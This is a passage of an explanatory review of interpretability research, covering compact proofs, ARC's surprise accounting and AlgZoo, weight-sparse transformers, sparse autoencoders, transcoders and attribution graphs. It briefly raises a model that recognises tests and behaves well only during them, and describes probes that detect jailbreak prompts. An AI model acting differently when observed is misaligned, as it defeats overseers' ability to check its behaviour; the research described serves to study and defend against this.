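The 34-million-step proof uses only a small part of the explanation. Gross and colleagues showed that if one of these networks is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated inputs built from them, so the program has far fewer cases to check. The shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, which lets the program treat all sufficiently small numbers together by assuming the worst case among them.

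Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding, and the researchers couldn't shorten the parts that dealt with things they didn't understand. They knew that the head copies numbers, for example, but not how its weights do this, so the program had to multiply out the matrices involved. Among proofs of similar length, the bound also tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The method can therefore be used to grade explanations without anyone judging whether they sound convincing, which Christiano's replacement test is also meant to do.

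The results are discouraging, though. The network has about 8,000 parameters, and the explanation is simple and apparently correct, but using most of it still lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

### Small errors that add up

Much of the difficulty comes from small errors that the explanation doesn't account for. Suppose an explanation has 100 steps, each right on 99 percent of inputs, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. If mistakes at different steps are independent, all 100 steps are right on 0.99¹⁰⁰ of inputs, or about 37 percent. To get 99 percent overall, each step would have to be right on about 99.99 percent of inputs.

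The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the mistakes may not be independent. If all the steps fail on the same inputs, the explanation is right on 99 percent of inputs. If each step fails on a different 1 percent, the explanation is right on none. Unless someone can rule out this worst case, a proof can't guarantee any accuracy above zero.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a table of the attention from each number to every other. A single pattern, the effect of size, describes the table almost perfectly. But computing the table means multiplying several matrices, and they wanted to reduce that work by simplifying each matrix first. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the program calculated the total for the worst possible combination of errors. That total was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound worthless.

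This is a serious problem for anyone planning to explain a large network one region at a time. Even if every region had a good explanation, the explanations together could still guarantee nothing about the network, because nobody knows how the leftover errors interact. In practice the errors may often cancel or fade, and the modular-addition network improved when researchers deleted what they hadn't explained. But Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason why errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

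### Measuring surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs and which Christiano now leads, has taken up that suggestion. ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of its loss or accuracy derived from the weights, without running it on sample inputs. ARC researcher Mike Winer describes the rule as never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles what you have seen. ARC aims to catch rare and dangerous behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million test runs will probably miss it, and a model that can recognise a test may behave well during it.

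One of ARC's two ways of grading an estimate is to compare it with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. ARC conjectures that for any amount of computation, some method that works from the weights is at least as accurate as sampling.

The other way is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. A fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise, and an event with a 1 in 2,048 chance has 11, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The total is the surprise in the facts about the weights that the explanation relies on, plus the surprise that remains in the network's accuracy once you know those facts. Without an explanation, the network's high accuracy is very surprising. Listing the right answers it gives removes that surprise, but the list is itself a long series of coincidences. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than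 the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, which roughly measures how far training narrowed down the possible weights.

### Three networks from AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which ARC published as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand networks completely. ARC has worked mostly on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

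The smallest network in the post has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers divided the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the network's two logits is a weighted difference of the inputs. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network is right almost everywhere because two coefficients match to within 1 part in 2,048, and the small mismatch causes the errors.

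The explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the rough sizes of four of them.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions.
- 22 bits for the two close matches, at 11 bits each.

ARC thinks training plausibly used about that many bits, so it considers the network fully understood. The estimate took a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match its accuracy.

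The researchers could also write a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. After the network reads both numbers, one neuron holds the second minus the first and the other holds the first minus the second, with negative values set to zero. If the network reads 3 and then 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, so it picks the second number.

Checking regions one by one works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries in the weights, much as the Circuits team did with rotated curve detectors. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling, and ARC says it "more-or-less" understands the network.

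The third network has 432 parameters and 16 neurons. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers followed the incremental strategy almost exactly. They found two neurons that take hardly any input from the others and together keep track of the largest number so far. They then added two neurons that depend mainly on that pair, and then a fifth. Some of these neurons help to compute the largest number when one particular number is left out, which is useful for finding the second-largest number. In the sequence 3, 9, 7, for example, leaving out the 9 makes the second-largest number, 7, the largest.

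ARC got stuck after explaining five of the network's 16 neurons, or 31 percent, about the same share as in InceptionV1. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the errors in the approximations grew as the neurons became more complicated. ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's 16 don't correspond to any of them. The explanation is incomplete by ARC's standard because it didn't produce an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

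People outside ARC have since described more of the neurons, largely by observing activations. ARC's standard, however, requires them to deduce the behaviour from the weights. At the end of August 2026, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, still described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

### Starting from random weights

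ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes how to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it. The method tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer. For example, if a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then setting the negative values to zero gives an average activation of about 0.4, whatever the individual inputs are. The full method also tracks how the distributions differ from bell curves.

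This method beats sampling for wide networks. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. They could also estimate the probability of some events too rare for sampling to find.

The method gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC launched a public contest to improve it, starting with networks of eight hidden layers. The contest moved to 32 layers in June, with total prizes of more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which introduced the method, leaves open whether any estimate from the weights can match sampling for very deep random networks.

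Trained networks are harder still to explain, because training creates specific patterns that random weights don't have. ARC reported some progress on trained two-layer networks in *Competing with sampling*, but it has no general method. Its plan resembles a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so an explanation of random networks is the base case, and the inductive step would update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. This strategy is also incremental, but it extends the explanation one training step at a time instead of one group of neurons at a time. It may never produce an explanation that a person can read, and ARC says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability".

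The inductive step is mostly missing. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a 2025 critique, argued that any automatic search for explanations would have to choose which parts of a model's behaviour to devote its limited resources to, and that nobody knew how to do this. According to a later reply, the plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to need such a procedure. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

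Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, but less than 50 percent likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training. He thinks that if the plan fails, there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

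### Whether tiny models teach anything about large ones

ARC argues that interpretability researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so a full explanation of one would have to cover that ability. If researchers can't explain a 432-parameter network that does only this, ARC doubts that they are ready to explain a model with billions of parameters.

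Olah worries that small models may be the wrong ones to practise on. He expects them to fall into a "Valley of Confused Abstractions", where features are muddled. A researcher could spend years working out muddled features that a more capable model wouldn't contain.

Christiano wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* that he was "intuitively a bit skeptical" of the valley and expected smaller models to be easier, but he acknowledged that Olah had far more experience, including with tiny models. He also thought projects on very small image classifiers had a good chance of turning into exercises in defining what it means to "understand" something as simple as a linear regression. ARC has spent much of its time on such definitions, though that work has produced two useful results, surprise accounting and the comparison with sampling.

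The 432-parameter network gives some support to Olah's view. The clean solution that ARC wrote by hand needs 22 neurons, but the trained network has only 16, so it may have learned a messier one. The modular-addition network is about 500 times larger and much easier to understand, perhaps because it has more neurons than it needs. This comparison is weak evidence because the tasks differ and Nanda and colleagues used a less demanding standard than ARC did. A better test would be to train wider networks to find the second-largest number and see whether they are easier to explain.

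Even if Christiano is right about the valley, the algorithms in tiny networks may not help much with language models. Modular addition has a short mathematical solution, while much of what a language model does depends on a great many separate facts. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar argument about recognising objects. Nanda and colleagues also warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work for a task that a single circuit solves, and that larger models have more circuits and harder tasks. The evidence about methods carries over more readily. Accumulated errors caused some of the proofs to fail in a one-layer network whose mechanism researchers already knew, and a larger network has many more places for errors to enter.

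## Language models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train a language model to be easier to interpret, instead of practising on tiny networks that do arithmetic. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero. A neuron in these models has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary transformer. This makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

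### Training and pruning

The models are similar in design to GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. The number it keeps falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. Each is a single neuron or channel, where a channel is one of the numbers that make up the residual stream or a head's queries, keys and values. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

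To find a circuit, a second program learns which nodes to keep, balancing the task loss against the number of nodes. It mean-ablates the others, setting each to its average activation over the training data. The circuit normally has to reach a loss of 0.15, meaning it typically gives the right option a probability of about 86 percent.

This test is stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit, because pieces of Python code have much less in common than the sentences in that test did. The averages therefore provide the circuit with less useful information.

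### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with a single one, and a string that opens with a double mark has to close with a double one. The circuit for this task works as follows:

1. When the model reads the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP turn it into two signals in the residual stream. The first signal is positive for either kind of mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
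2. In a later layer, one attention head uses the first signal as its key. The query at the end of the string is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head uses the second signal as its value, and copies it to the end of the string.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

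The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. By comparison, each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit has 64 channels.

The number of connections also indicates how hard it would be to extend the explanation. The quotation circuit's two central neurons and two central attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without data from the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 edges, and components they omitted from their description have another 1,217.

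The bracket circuit provides the best evidence that these explanations are correct. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a list inside another list. If this is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and stray brackets in a comment caused it to close a simple list twice. Because the researchers tested these predictions on the full model, the results can't be a side effect of pruning.

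Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, so others could take much longer.

### Size, capability and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one (an ordinary model with few or no zero weights) that predicted code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss.

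Counting edges favours sparse models, because they have fewer edges to count. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 percent of the weights from trained image classifiers and then retrained them to recover their accuracy. The pruned models' circuits had about a third as many weights as the original models' circuits but slightly more nodes. However, Zhang removed the weights after training, while Gao's models did most of their learning under the restriction. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on small models trained on children's stories and counted nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the advantage was smaller and less consistent on a third task. So sparse training probably simplifies circuits, though the factor of 16 depends on what researchers count.

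Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions. For example, spreading a million nonzero weights over 10,000 neurons instead of 1,000 reduces the connections per neuron from 1,000 to 100. A wider model also has more possible connections, so training can select which ones to keep from a larger set.

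Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The chips that run language models are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think they can never match dense ones, so they don't expect to train a leading model this way.

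The researchers aim to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size. The forum post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives GPT-3's level of ability as an example. Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes a nearer goal, an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Gao expects studying it to teach researchers a lot about creating an interpretable GPT-2. This strategy is also incremental, but each step is a more capable model instead of a neighbouring part of the same model.

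### Circuits that pruning may invent

Gao concedes that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which the circuits don't fully pass. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help.

Drori's experiments give reasons to doubt this. In one, the pruning program had to find a circuit for a nonsense task: completing "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, which ends in "he" or "she", needed about 10. The program searched so many combinations of nodes that it found one that produced a behaviour the model presumably never had.

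Another experiment used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. But the two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times and tested the successful circuits on sentences with two names of the same gender. The full model got 81 percent of these right, but many of the circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability because, unlike the model, they used the second name's gender to choose the pronoun.

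Transformers also rescale their activations between layers, which can make a pruned circuit look stronger than it is. Suppose a node contributes 1 to a signal of size 10. After the model rescales the signal to size 1, the node contributes 0.1. If pruning shrinks the signal to 2 before rescaling, the same node contributes 0.5. When Drori kept the scaling from the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

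Drori mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, and later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Drori also blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. The results cast little doubt on the bracket circuit, because it correctly predicted the full model's mistakes. They are a bigger problem for the 16-fold comparison, which relies on automatic pruning. A commenter suggested a tougher test in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to ablate. The comparison would be more convincing if sparse models still had much smaller circuits under a test like this.

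### The rest of the network

Gao also concedes that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the isolated circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain unexplained.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how much of a model researchers can explain without first choosing a task. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLPs and set each to zero to see where the model's predictions changed in a large body of text. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

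To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then removed it only where the rule applied. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss by 8, and restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss by only 1, the rule covers most of the places where the weight matters. A rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the effect and could apply to no more than half of the text.

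On text that the language model hadn't seen, such rules reliably worked for 15 percent of the sampled weights in OpenAI's sparse model, 9.6 percent in Drori's sparse model, 1.5 percent in a dense model of the same design, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, another dense model. So sparse training makes individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero ones still have no adequate description. The true share could be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning. But knowing when a weight matters is far from enough to pass Olah's parameter test, which requires explaining why the weight has the value it does.

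A later architecture limits activations instead of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate that neuron. It was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. This makes random neurons look much more readable than Gao's concession suggests, though the stories are simple and the test doesn't measure how the neurons work together. The circuits the team extracted for 15 individual predictions had a median of 12 neurons, but a circuit for one prediction may not work on another.

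### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Explaining a sparse model may teach researchers little about the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them. Before each attention and MLP layer, a bridge translates activations between the two models in both directions. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start the calculation in one model and finish it in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

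In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single" and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a way that researchers can find and change, but not that it computes the type using the same steps as the sparse model.

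Gao's essay suggests using bridges to explain a small slice of an existing model. The sparse model would have to match the dense one only on a very specific kind of text, which should take far fewer resources than matching it on everything. The 2025 paper proposes tasks that matter for safety, such as deception or refusing requests. The essay also suggests making only part of a network sparse and using gradient routing, a technique that controls which parts of a network learn from which data, to confine the behaviour to that part.

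Neither suggestion would solve the problem of size. Commenting on the announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could handle a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. A slice would also not show what the dense model does on other text, or whether it has another way to produce the same behaviour.

Other researchers have made existing models sparser without training them from scratch. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained models with up to 7 billion parameters so that their attention heads attend to as few earlier positions as possible. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 0.44 percent of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the retrained models had up to 100 times fewer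 edges, but the retraining left the MLPs as dense as before.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead approximated each of GPT-2 small's 48 attention and MLP matrices as the product of two sparse ones. After some retraining, the resulting model predicted text as well as one trained to be sparse from the start, with less than 1 percent as much data. But almost a third of its weights were nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in Gao's sparsest models. The team also tested the method on a 27-billion-parameter model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

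These methods start from a model that people already use, which partly answers the objection, but retraining can change how the model works. Gao and colleagues give two other reasons to expect sparse and dense models to work alike. The two kinds of model predict the same tokens poorly, and the long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Neither similarity is strong evidence, because models can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

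Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate their sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons. Researchers therefore can't expect to match a dense network's neurons one to one with those of a sparse model, even when both do the same job. Gao hopes that larger patterns, such as the way an attention head finds and copies a quotation mark, appear in both kinds of model. Researchers could test this directly by using a sparse model to predict a dense model's mechanism, then looking for that mechanism in the dense model's weights.

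## Splitting a whole model into components at once

The main alternative to the incremental strategy is whole-model decomposition, in which researchers first split the entire model into components and then trace circuits. They don't have to guess which region to study, and the components should be easier to interpret than neurons or attention heads. The approach also works on dense models that people already use, so researchers don't have to train a sparse model and hope that it works like the dense one.

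### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. If x stands for the activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder calculates:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)
x̂ = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. The first formula gives the activity of each feature, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the original activations. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activity. There are usually many more features than neurons, in line with the superposition hypothesis.

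Training minimises this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Suppose λ is 0.1, and turning on one more feature with an activity of 1 would reduce the squared error by 0.05. The penalty would rise by 0.1, more than the error would fall, so training leaves the feature off. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the most active features, but they still trade accuracy for sparsity.

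Researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. Barez and colleagues date feature extraction from models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. But an autoencoder only describes what the activations contain at one point in the model, not how the model computes one feature from others.

### Replacing the neurons with features

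A transcoder comes closer to explaining computation. It reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features do the job that the neurons did. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a version called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is:

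ŷ₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

Here f₁ is the activity of the features that read at layer 1, and D₁₃ contains what those features write to layer 3. The training loss again combines the squared error summed over all layers with a sparsity penalty.

The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then replaced all the MLPs with these features to produce a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top next-token prediction 50 percent of the time. The team tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

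A replacement that is wrong half the time on these tokens can't explain much by itself, and its errors grow from layer to layer. The team therefore builds a separate "local" replacement model for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends and how the model rescales its activations. They keep both fixed from then on.
2. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
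3. Each feature's total input is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens in the prompt and the error terms. A feature with an activity of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5.
4. A program draws these contributions as a network of nodes and edges, called an attribution graph, and removes those with little influence on the answer.

The local replacement gives exactly the same output as the original only because the error terms make up the difference, so the match is no evidence that anyone understands the model. A better indication is the share of the graph's influence that comes from features rather than errors.

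Pruning makes the graphs readable but less complete. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes a graph accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, but cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers also group related features by hand.

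### From Dallas to Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or it could first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas.

The attribution graph contains two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the first, "Dallas" activates a group of features related to Texas, and "capital" activates a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. Both groups then promote "Austin". The second route is more direct and doesn't pass through Texas.

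The researchers tested this account on the original model. When they pushed the Dallas features to negative values, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital instead, the model no longer answered with a capital.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They ran the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model output "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap shouldn't have produced California's capital.

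This is good evidence for the two-step route, but the tests are coarse because the team changed whole groups of features at once, while the graph makes much finer predictions about individual features. The intervention method also guarantees some of the predicted effects on features in earlier layers, so the changes in the model's final answer are stronger evidence.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method has spread beyond Anthropic. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI, have replicated and extended it.

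### What the graphs leave out

Fixing the attention patterns makes the calculations simple, but the graph then can't show why a head attended where it did. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally, and when the word "Aunt" appears again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the induction mechanism that found it, which researchers had already explained in much smaller models by studying attention heads. The same problem occurs with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

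A second gap comes from the transcoder's reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5 percent, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7 percent with 235 active features. Some prompts are worse than these averages. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders probably handle unusual prompts like this one badly because the prompts differ from the training text, yet an auditor would be especially interested in them.

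Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but they may not remove it. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the contexts that larger autoencoders reconstruct poorly are mostly the same as for smaller ones. Part of the error can't be predicted linearly from the activations, and this part seems to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn than the rest does.

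Larger dictionaries also split features into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each relevant feature was active on only some. The features became less general as the transcoder grew.

Even an accurate transcoder can compute the right output differently from the original model. For a prompt about capital cities, the team found signs that the model's features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder represents this whole interaction with a few features near the start, which makes the graph shorter but may misrepresent how the model works. To measure such differences, the researchers made the same change in a local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1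 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

### Converting the error into computation

It is hard to tell how serious a given error is. Many papers report "loss recovered", which compares a model that uses the autoencoder's copy of its activations with a model whose activations have been set to zero:

loss recovered = (loss after zeroing − loss with autoencoder) ÷ (loss after zeroing − original loss)

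Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has argued that this score makes autoencoders look much better than they are. Zeroing the activations practically destroys the model's performance, so the denominator is huge and a score above 90 percent is easy to get. Bushnaq prefers to measure how much computation is needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. By that measure, inserting a single autoencoder usually degrades a model to the level of one trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Tracing circuits requires autoencoders in several layers at once, which could degrade the model further.

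The two measures differ so much because a model's loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly later. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model whose loss reached 3.02 after 8 percent of its training and 2.71 at the end. Suppose that zeroing some of its activations raised the loss to 10.71. An autoencoder that gave a loss of 3.02 would then score (10.71 − 3.02) ÷ (10.71 − 2.71), or 96 percent, despite losing the improvement from the last 92 percent of training.

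*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that inserting an autoencoder's reconstructions into OpenAI's GPT-4 gave it the same loss as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation. The autoencoder had 16 million features and covered a single layer.

The conversion is rough, because researchers have to estimate how a model's loss would have fallen with different amounts of training. A decomposition can also be useful without capturing everything, as the Dallas example shows. But explaining a whole model requires knowing what the decomposition misses, and the abilities a model gains late in training, when the loss hardly changes, may be among the most important to explain.

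A low error doesn't guarantee that the features are right, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes tests on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs captured about 71 percent of the variance in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can check whether separate training runs find the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders of several sizes from different random starting points. About 30 percent of features had a close match in another run when the transcoder had 32,000 features, compared with about 2 percent when it had a million. The few matching features in the largest transcoder were active more often than the rest and accounted for about 14 percent of all activations. In every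 transcoder but the largest, most of the matching features also corresponded to single neurons in the original model, so it is unclear whether the decomposition was needed.

### Harmful requests and simple probes

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting from a model's activations whether a user wanted help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should make it possible to do something otherwise difficult.

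The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how to weight the activations. The team compared it with probes limited to a few autoencoder features. They expected a simple rule built from meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training examples. They trained both kinds of probe on prompts that included some jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks.

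The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The comparison favours linear probes in one respect, since they can learn any direction that separates the labelled examples, while an autoencoder learns its features without reference to the task. The model may also lack a single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. But the team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's copy of the activations, and these did significantly worse on new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations. This suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

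The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data, such as formatting differences that revealed which prompts were harmful. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods found flawed data about as well, and that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve the results.

Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are unlikely to transform the field, and lowered the priority of further research on them. They still consider autoencoders useful for exploring mysterious behaviour. Their experiment is a weaker test of attribution graphs, because detecting harmful intent doesn't require an explanation of how the model computes its answer. The information lost in the copy is a problem for both detection and explanation.

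### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights, which do the computing, whereas autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, which are the results. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) introduced the first version, which treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into several lists that add up to the original. Each list should represent one mechanism. The method is optimized to find simple lists and to use as few of them as possible on any one input.

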